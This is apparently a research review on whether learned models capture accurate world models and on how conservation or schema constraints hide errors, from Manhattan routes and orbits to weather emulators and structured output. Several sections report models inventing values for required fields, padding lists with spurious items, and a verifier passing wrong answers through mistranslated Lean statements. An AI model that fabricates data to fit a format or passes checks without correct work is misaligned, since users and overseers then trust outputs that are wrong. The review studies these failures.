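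Some mistranslations are easy to notice. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5 instead of 3. Translating "a − b + b = a" using natural numbers therefore gives a statement that compiles but is false, so no proof of it will pass.

Other mistranslations make a statement too easy to prove. Suppose an exercise is about a negative whole number n, and the translator declares n to be a natural number less than zero. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, even that 1 equals 2.

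Mistranslation was also the main reason the Lean check in JURY-RL, the training method described earlier, accepted some wrong answers. A stricter proof checker wouldn't have caught those mistranslations, because the proofs were valid for the mistranslated statements.

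## Can a model obey the rules of its world and still misrepresent it?

A model can make legal moves almost every time and still treat one place as two. Similarly, a simulated pendulum can conserve energy exactly while being on the wrong side of its swing. Building a true physical law into a simulator helps most in long runs, where small violations would otherwise add up. In other cases it may barely change accuracy, and some methods only move the error to another variable.

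A plan validator needs written rules, but a neural network trained on examples has none to inspect. Researchers therefore have to infer its world model from its behavior or internal activity.

### Directions around Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024) trained three networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, based on records of taxi rides. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and the third from random routes. All three produced legal routes between new pairs of points 96% to 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

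Legal moves are weak evidence that a model represents its world accurately. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Any column is a legal choice until it fills up, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore devised two stricter tests:

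- *Compression* compares two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination. The same streets lie ahead, so the network should allow the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction* compares two routes that lead to different situations. Perhaps a driver can go north or east from either intersection, but only one of them allows east and then north. Recall is the share of such differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

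| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones that still left a way to the destination. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random routes stayed at 97% or above even when half of its turns were replaced.

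Yet that network's map was wrong too. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that its routes implied, some streets labeled northwest ran east, and some would have to pass above others. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

So a wrong map doesn't always make a model fragile. The compression test is also strict, because a pair of routes scores zero if their continuations differ at all. The distinction scores matched the detour results better.

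### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a network learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its R², the share of the variation in positions that it accounted for, was above 0.9999. The researchers then asked whether it had learned Newton's law, which makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to

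m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

To find out, they trained the network further on some true forces, had it predict others, and used software to search for a formula that fitted the predictions. The software found a different formula in each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

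That comparison favors the simple model, because a planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues tried to compensate by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. Not knowing the masses can't explain the whole failure, though. In a test on our solar system, the researchers scaled each planet's forces so that its mass no longer mattered, and the predictions were still poor.

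Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the network's design. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were neighbors, so it never learned an accurate map of space. They trained new networks on continuous positions, varied how many past positions each could use, and checked how accurately a simple formula could recover physical quantities from the networks' internal activity.

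With 100 past positions, the network represented the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it represented the force almost exactly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues had an easier task because every sun had the same mass, so the force depended only on position.

The network with the longer history made more accurate forecasts, even though it represented the force less well. It didn't misrepresent the orbits, because they are ellipses. But a fitted ellipse, unlike a law of force, wouldn't predict what happens when a second star passes by.

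### Learning just enough of the board

Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, then trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces in the wrong places but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Like the networks that satisfied the rules of addition while misreading digits, these seem to have learned little more than their training required.

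That partial knowledge was still useful. Another test measured whether a network, after training on a few new labels, treats identical boards alike and different boards differently. Learning to predict moves improved neither of a transformer's two scores on this test and made one worse. But the same training raised its accuracy at judging which player had more pieces from 75% to 96%. So a network can score poorly on this test and still have learned something reusable about the board.

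### Legal actions with low probabilities

A model's internal activity can also separate legal actions from illegal ones when its output probabilities do not. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on plans for stacking blocks and for moving packages. On new problems of the same size, 97% to 100% of its plans were valid. A probe of the model's internal activity classified proposed actions as legal or illegal almost without error.

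The researchers then stopped at a random point in each plan and ranked every possible next action by the probability the model gave it. The middle columns show how often every legal action ranked above every illegal one. The last two columns show results on problems with six blocks, after training on only three to five.

| Training plans | Legal ranked above illegal, blocks | Legal ranked above illegal, packages | Valid plans, six blocks | Goals reached, six blocks |
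|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 80% | 82% | 72% | 0% |
| Random actions, no repeated states | 36% | 33% | 53% | 53% |
| Plans from a planner | 9% | 4% | 64% | 59% |

The model may be able to recognize legal actions despite the low scores in the bottom row. Plans from a planner contain only useful actions, so a model trained on them learns to put nearly all its probability on one good choice. It may then give a legal but pointless action as little probability as an illegal one. Developers who used these probabilities to judge legality would make many mistakes, even though the model's internal activity encodes which actions are legal.

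Emami and colleagues conclude that training on a wider range of states generally improves world models, but their results are mixed. Training on plain random actions gave the best rankings by far, yet on the larger problems that model never reached a goal, even though most of its plans were legal. Removing repeated states from the random plans, which was meant to broaden them further, helped the model reach goals but made the rankings worse.

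### Do these findings apply to models in general?

These experiments show that a high rate of legal moves doesn't establish an accurate world model, but they don't rule out learning one from sequences. What a network learns depends heavily on its training data. In the 2024 study, an Othello network trained on championship games failed both the compression and distinction tests, while one trained on synthetic games did well on both and played almost perfectly after forced moves.

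Most of these networks were also small and trained on a single kind of data. There is less evidence about general-purpose language models, and it comes from models that are now out of date. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about where three people were sitting, but scored only 21% on compression when the clues left several arrangements open. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given 10 of the 450 forces in each of five solar systems and mostly predicted the rest poorly. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognize the quantity rather than misunderstood gravity.

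### A pendulum in the wrong place

Developers can build a physical law into a network instead of relying on the network to learn it. This fixes some errors but not others, as a pendulum shows. Let x be the pendulum's position and v its velocity, each scaled so that its largest value is 1. For small swings without friction, the energy is proportional to x² + v². The states with the correct energy form a circle, and the pendulum's state goes around it once per full swing.

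Suppose a simulation stays exactly on this circle but moves around it 1% too slowly.

| Full swings of the real pendulum | Real position | Simulated position | Simulated velocity | Simulated energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 25 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

After 50 swings, the simulated pendulum is half a swing behind the real one and on the opposite side. Its energy has been correct throughout, so checking the energy would not reveal the error.

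Now suppose the timing is right, but the swing grows by 1% each time. After 50 swings, the simulated pendulum moves 1.64 times as far as it should. Scaling x and v back to the correct energy after every step would remove this error, because energy conservation determines how far the pendulum swings, though not when.

If the timing is wrong, correcting the energy can make the position less accurate. Suppose the simulation is half a swing behind and has lost half its range, so it gives a position of −0.5 when the real one is 1. Restoring the energy moves it to −1, and the error grows from 1.5 to 2. The guarantee for coherent probabilities doesn't apply here because it requires a set of valid points without dents or holes, and the valid points here form a circle around a hole.

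### What Hamiltonian networks conserve

*Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski, 2019) introduced a network that learns a formula for a system's energy and derives the motion from it. This network learned faster and generalized better than an ordinary one, and energy conservation seemed a natural explanation.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, tested this explanation on simulated pendulums with several links or springs. They measured violations and forecast errors separately:

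- **Violation:** The networks conserve the energy they have learned, which can differ from the true energy. Their error in the true energy grew steadily over time. Among networks with similar forecast errors, Hamiltonian ones violated true conservation about as much as ordinary ones.
- **Forecast error:** Hamiltonian networks did forecast more accurately. But ordinary networks caught up on many systems once the researchers built in the fact that velocity is the rate of change of position, which left only the acceleration to learn.

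Hamiltonian networks kept some of their lead on pendulums described by angles, probably because the formula for the energy is simpler than the one for the acceleration. On pendulums with friction, where mechanical energy isn't conserved, the standard version fitted the data poorly.

### Moving the error to another variable

Climate models have to conserve energy and water over decades. In *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) trained networks to replace the part of a climate model that calculates the effects of clouds and rising air. One network, the constrained one, predicted all but four of its more than 200 outputs directly, then calculated the last four from four conservation laws.

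This reduced violations to about a billionth of a percent. The average squared error was up to 3% worse than that of the best unconstrained network. A large gain was unlikely, because four equations can rule out only four of the roughly 200 independent ways the outputs can be wrong.

The calculated outputs also had larger errors than they otherwise would have. To see why, suppose 100 units of water enter a column of air, 60 fall as rain and 40 stay, and a network predicts 62 and 41.

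| | Rain | Water that stays | Total | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Original prediction | 62 | 41 | 103 | 5 |
| Keep the rain, calculate the rest | 62 | 38 | 100 | 8 |
| Nearest values that balance | 60.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 0.5 |

A variable calculated from the others inherits all their errors. When Beucler and colleagues calculated the outputs for a different altitude instead, the extra error moved to that altitude. Giving those outputs more weight in training removed the extra error there but raised the overall error.

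As with incoherent probabilities, adjusting a model's outputs to the nearest values that balance reduces the total squared error if the true values balance, but it can make individual variables less accurate.

Enforcing conservation improved the network's predictions of the combined heating and moistening of each column, but not of the separate parts. It also did not guarantee accuracy in a climate warmer than the one in the training data.

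### Weather forecasts and long runs

Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, trained two versions of FuXi, an AI weather model. One version corrected its humidity, rainfall and temperature at every six-hour step to conserve dry air, water and energy.

The corrections reduced violations of dry air conservation by 80% to 95%. The water budget imbalance fell from billions of kilograms to thousands or less, and the energy imbalance became about ten million times smaller.

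Forecast errors improved much less. The largest gain was in rainfall, where the unconstrained version often predicted drizzle in dry places. Its rainfall forecasts at one and two days were about 20% worse than the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The constrained version was only slightly worse than the European forecast for the first three days and 5% to 7% better at longer ranges. Sha and colleagues explain that too much drizzle makes the global total too high, so the correction reduces rain everywhere, including where the forecast was right. This raises the training error, so the model learns to predict less drizzle.

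For temperature, pressure and wind, both versions beat the conventional forecast by 5% to 8% at ten days, so most of that lead didn't come from the constraints. The constrained version pulled further ahead from about the fourth day. For radiation and surface heat, its errors were only 0.3% to 0.5% lower than the unconstrained version's.

If conservation prevents drift, the gains from enforcing it should grow with time. A model that loses 0.01% of its air at every six-hour step will have lost only 0.4% after ten days, but 14% after a year. That error is tolerable in a ten-day forecast but not in a climate simulation. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) found that over ten days, the AI model GraphCast lost dry air and gained water, while Pangu-Weather's simulated atmosphere dried out. The European Centre's conventional model also lost a little water and energy, because its developers put short-term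 accuracy ahead of long-term conservation.

AI weather models usually learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also serves as the standard for accuracy. *WIND* (2026) notes that ERA5 doesn't strictly conserve mass or energy because of how it combines observations with a weather model. A forecast that conserves both perfectly therefore can't match ERA5 perfectly, even though the real atmosphere does conserve them.

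Correct totals can also hide a wrong distribution. Both versions of FuXi lost fine detail at the same rate. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that some AI weather models had realistic total energy but moved it unrealistically between large and small weather patterns.

### When the correction does the model's work

Sha and two colleagues later found that a correction can also stop a model from learning. In *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators* (Chapman, Schreck and Sha, 2026), a climate model multiplied its predicted rainfall everywhere by

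r = (evaporation − increase in atmospheric water) / predicted rainfall,

using global totals, so that the water budget always balanced. Training scored only the corrected rainfall. If the model had predicted half as much rain everywhere, r would have doubled and the corrected result would have been the same, so nothing in the score kept the original amount realistic.

| | Start of training | After 18 rounds |
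|---|---|---|
| Violation after correction | None | None |
| Size of the correction | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Error in total rainfall, before correction | −4.0% | −19.8% |
| Error in total rainfall, after correction | −1.7% | −0.5% |

The corrected total became more accurate while the model's own prediction got much worse. By then, the total depended almost entirely on the predicted evaporation and atmospheric water. If the model had overestimated evaporation by 10%, the correction would have passed that error on to the rainfall. The correction also multiplied rainfall by the same factor everywhere, so it couldn't fix a forecast that put the rain in the wrong region.

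Chapman and colleagues solved the problem by scoring the rainfall before correction and penalizing any imbalance in it, while still correcting the final output. The necessary correction fell below 1% within one round and stayed near zero for the next 64. In shorter tests, either change alone prevented the drift. They didn't test whether the new training made the forecasts more accurate.

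## Does enforcement hide errors from those who use the output?

Enforcement can hide errors, and with small models it can also cause them. In one test, enforcing a schema raised the share of replies that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%. Larger models usually produce valid output without enforcement, so a schema check would miss most of their errors anyway, but some still make up a value when a required field doesn't allow "unknown". There seems to be no direct test of whether people trust an answer more because it fits a schema.

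### The constraint tax

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters 1,000 problems each, on arithmetic, joining letters, tracking objects, logic and calendar requests. Each model answered the same problems in several ways. In one, the prompt asked for JSON. In another, blocking enforced a schema with room only for the answer. Ray defines the *constraint tax* as the accuracy that a model loses to the constraint on the same problems:

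max(0, accuracy without enforcement − accuracy with enforcement).

| | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, valid or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid and wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

In the earlier example of 100 receipts, enforcement raised both accuracy and silent errors. Here silent errors rose while accuracy fell, probably in part because the schema left the models no room to show their working. SmolLM2, one of the three models, became more accurate with enforcement, so its tax is zero, but its silent errors still rose by 37.4 points.

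Ray's figures also show how well a violation predicted a wrong answer. On the logic problems, 82% of valid replies were right, compared with 14% of invalid ones, so a violation was a good sign of a wrong answer. On arithmetic, only 10% of valid replies were right, compared with 43% of invalid ones, perhaps because replies that included some working tended to break the format. Over all the problems, valid and invalid replies were right about equally often. The violations were still useful because, out of every 100 replies, they kept about 31 wrong answers from reaching the next program, though they also kept out about 8 right ones.

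In a separate test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. All 104 entries that were wrong with enforcement had the wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, and a calendar program would have accepted them. The drop is odd because blocking invalid tokens should barely affect a model whose replies are already valid. The software may have enforced something that the validity check ignored, such as spacing or the order of the fields.

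### Which errors does enforcement fix?

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or choosing which software functions to call. The table compares no enforcement with XGrammar, one of the study's two blocking programs.

| Model | Valid, no enforcement | Valid, enforced | Content score, no enforcement | Content score, enforced |
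|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Enforcement completely fixed the receipt task for Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4-mini because their only errors were in format. Without it, both models extracted the correct prices but wrote them as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number.

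Another task required a model to search the web and then send an email. Qwen3 0.6B did only the search, and enforcement didn't correct this because the schema accepted a list with a single action. Llama 3.2 1B took both actions under enforcement and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue".

Only 6 of the 14 tasks came with expected answers, but the averages appear to cover all 14. Outputs for the other eight probably earned credit just for being valid, so the content scores make enforcement look better than it was. Each task is also worth 7 points because there are so few. Chavan's results are more favorable than Ray's mainly because most of these tasks involve copying or arranging information, which takes few intermediate steps.

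### Do these results apply to large models?

The large losses in Ray's study may not carry over to large models. A 3-billion-parameter model still lost 15.3 points of accuracy, but neither Ray nor Chavan tested a model with more than 4 billion parameters. Singh and colleagues compared 21 models of up to 358 billion parameters. They also tested enforcement on three commercial models using meeting transcripts, where it changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points.

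The weak link between validity and correctness does carry over. When GPT-5.4 extracted data from text, 99.97% of its replies fitted the schema without enforcement, but fewer than half matched the answer key in every field. Some of those mismatches are harmless, because the key allows little variation in wording. Still, a developer who relied on schema violations to find this model's errors would miss almost all of them, so enforcement would remove very few warnings.

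### Fields with no way to say "unknown"

A required field can cause an error even when the model recognizes that the information is missing. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. Any specific answer had to be invented. The table shows how often each model invented one.

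| Model | Free text | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case, because it almost never invented a reaction unless the format required one. Most of the open models also invented reactions in free text, so the format can't be the main cause of their errors.

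These tests requested the schema but did not enforce it. Haiku refused to fill in the fields in all 40 trials, and Opus in 39 of 53. A program would have rejected these refusals as invalid, although they were the honest replies. Enforcement would have prevented the models from refusing in prose. Usman tested enforcement only on five open models, which invented a reaction 98% to 100% of the time.

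The type of field also matters. Given a support ticket for a call that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 chose a customer mood from the permitted list in all 20 trials. In the customer quote field, which accepted any text, the model never invented a quote and wrote notes such as "no quote available".

Developers sometimes instruct models to make up values. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, prompts models to enter a default value in any required field they can't read. For text, the default is a row of # marks, which a reader would notice, but for a field with a fixed list of options, it is the first option, which looks like a real answer.

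### Lists that must have a minimum length

In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) studied schemas that set a minimum number of list entries. They asked eight open models to list items, such as the requests in an email, from documents that contained fewer than the required three or five.

| Schema | Lists with too many items |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% |
| Minimum stated but not enforced | 55.4% |
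| Minimum enforced | 90.1% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

In one example, an email contained a single request and the schema required at least three. The model listed the request, another sentence from the email, and "Thanks, Alan". Checking that each entry appears in the source wouldn't catch this, and about half of the extra entries passed such a check.

Schemas rarely require a list to have two or more entries, but 7.7% of the real schemas in one large collection require at least one entry in some list. For documents with nothing to list, enforcing a minimum of one entry raised the share of replies that listed something from 34.9% to 82.4%.

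### When a rule or a repair removes the evidence

A type rule can turn an odd but readable answer into an ordinary number. In Lijin's example, a field accepts only whole numbers, so a model about to write 51.7 can write the 51, but then the software blocks the decimal point. Similarly, a price tag might read "2 for 5.00". A clerk reading that text would know to work out the unit price. A numeric field might contain 5.00, 2.50 or 2.00, and nothing would show that the tag was unusual. Chavan's receipts show that the same kind of rule can be harmless, and none of these studies measures how often it destroys information.

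Automatic repair can replace a truthful answer with a false one. Many programs respond to an invalid reply by sending back the error message and asking again. Barali and Paudel did this when models returned lists shorter than the stated minimum. The share of these lists with more items than the correct answer rose from 10.0% before the retry to 69.0% after it for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 14.0% to 78.3% for the much larger Kimi K3. A program that kept only the final reply would have no record of the shorter list.

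The original output can also matter when a model reasons in prose before filling in a form. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) found that on some school math problems, the model miscopied its final answer into the answer field. Anyone who saw only the form would miss the better answer in the text above it.

### Do people trust well-formed outputs more?

Several papers suggest that enforcing structure hides errors from those who use the output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) states that people find well-structured, fluent output more trustworthy whether or not it is accurate, but it cites earlier work for this instead of testing it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 22 of 63 people reported high trust in AI summaries they hadn't checked, and suggests that a polished structure may reduce the urge to check. The study didn't vary the structure, so it can't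 show whether structure had this effect.

The closest evidence comes from *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 people with no training in data visualization who made charts with ChatGPT. Of the 178 charts, 42 were unusable or hard to use. Eight participants linked their trust to how clear the charts looked, even when the charts had flaws they hadn't noticed. The study recorded only three attempts to verify the data, and participants mostly checked when something was visibly wrong.

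*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found, in an experiment with 577 people, that those who saw an AI make more errors used it less. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who missed an error in a model's reasoning trusted it almost as much as when the reasoning was sound. If enforcement makes errors harder to see, people will probably rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies. A direct test would show people the same wrong value in valid JSON and in a malformed reply, and count how often they check it.

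### What an invalid output costs

The case for enforcement is that invalid outputs often contain good answers. In Ray's main test, about 39% of the right answers were in replies that broke the schema, so a strict program would have thrown them away. Unreadable replies can also hide what a model can do.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this with three small Qwen3 models that had to name one of ten tools or answer "None" if no tool fitted. Restricting the answer to those eleven options improved all three models' choice of tool in both English and Korean. For the 4-billion-parameter model in English, accuracy on requests that needed a tool rose from 12.9% to 72.5%.

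The restriction also made models less likely to answer "None". When no tool fitted, accuracy fell by 9 to 30 points in four of the six combinations of model and language and did not clearly rise in any. Calls to tools that had nothing to do with the request therefore became more common, replacing some of the unreadable replies.

Developers can enforce valid output without hiding the model's rule violations. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* describes a system that turns sentences into graphs of their meaning. It lets the model generate freely, checks the output, and regenerates it with invalid tokens blocked only if a token broke a rule. In a test on 2,960 graphs, none of the final outputs broke a rule, and they were identical to those produced by blocking from the start. Between 3% and 24% of outputs needed regenerating, depending on how the model had been trained. A developer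 using this method could record each violation before repairing it.

That record would not show that a model had invented a value for a required field, because filling in the field breaks no rule.

### Letting a model say that it doesn't know

Adding an "unknown" option works well for some models. In Usman's test, GPT-5.5 used it every time and Opus nearly every time, but most of the open models did not use it. Under enforcement, the five open models never used it for the fields about people's reactions, although the software allowed it.

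In Barali and Paudel's study, when the software enforced a minimum of one item, 82.4% of replies listed something from an empty document. Allowing "N/A" reduced this to 30.0%, slightly below the rate with no minimum. Allowing "N/A" worked less well with higher minimums, where half of the lists were still too long. When the software didn't enforce the minimum, telling models that fewer items were acceptable also removed the padding on average, but the share of real items they missed rose from 17.0% to 24.3%.

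Developers can test for both kinds of error by including documents with missing information. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for business documents, gives credit for correctly leaving a field blank and penalizes both invented values and missed ones.

### Recording how much blocking changed

Software could also record the feasible mass, which is the probability the model gave to the allowed tokens before the software blocked the rest. A low value might mean that the model was about to write something else, such as a refusal.

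Lee's study gives this idea limited support. Removing more of the probability at the first token predicted more harm, but only when blocking removed more than about 48% of it. This analysis was exploratory and used plain text prompts. In the chat format that most applications use, the typical share removed was between 85% and 100%, so an alarm set at 48% would have gone off for most requests.

Such false alarms occur partly because, as Reddy and colleagues note, feasible mass is often low at quotation marks and field names even when the model has the right answer. Recording feasible mass only where a value begins might work better, but this hasn't been tested.

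### Comparing answers and reviewing samples

Disagreement between two ways of getting an answer can reveal an error that passes a schema check, much as incoherent forecasts can. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, had four commercial models extract 22 facts from each of 91 articles about AI and brain imaging. In the table, answers that differed from the experts' only in wording count as correct.

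| Agreement among the four models | Number of answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 910 | 95.3% |
| Three agree | 330 | 72.7% |
| Two agree, the others differ from them and each other | 321 | 72.0% |

Agreement was much less reliable on difficult questions about research methods. All four models agreed on only 21 of these questions, and 8 of those 21 answers exactly matched the experts'.

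Sanlier and colleagues estimated that accepting unanimous answers, quickly checking those on which three models agreed, and fully reviewing the rest would reduce reviewers' work by about 59%. This assumes that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full review, but they didn't time any reviewers. Of the automatically accepted answers, 4.7% would still be wrong.

Reviewing a random sample of valid outputs can show how common silent errors are, including those that every model makes. If 20 of 200 sampled outputs are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 6% and 14%. But someone who reviews 5% of the outputs will see only about 5% of the errors, so most errors will still reach users until the system is fixed.

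Reviewers also miss errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged answers that an AI had extracted from documents, and 30% of the answers were wrong. People who trusted the AI more accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. A developer can measure this by adding outputs with known errors to the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch.
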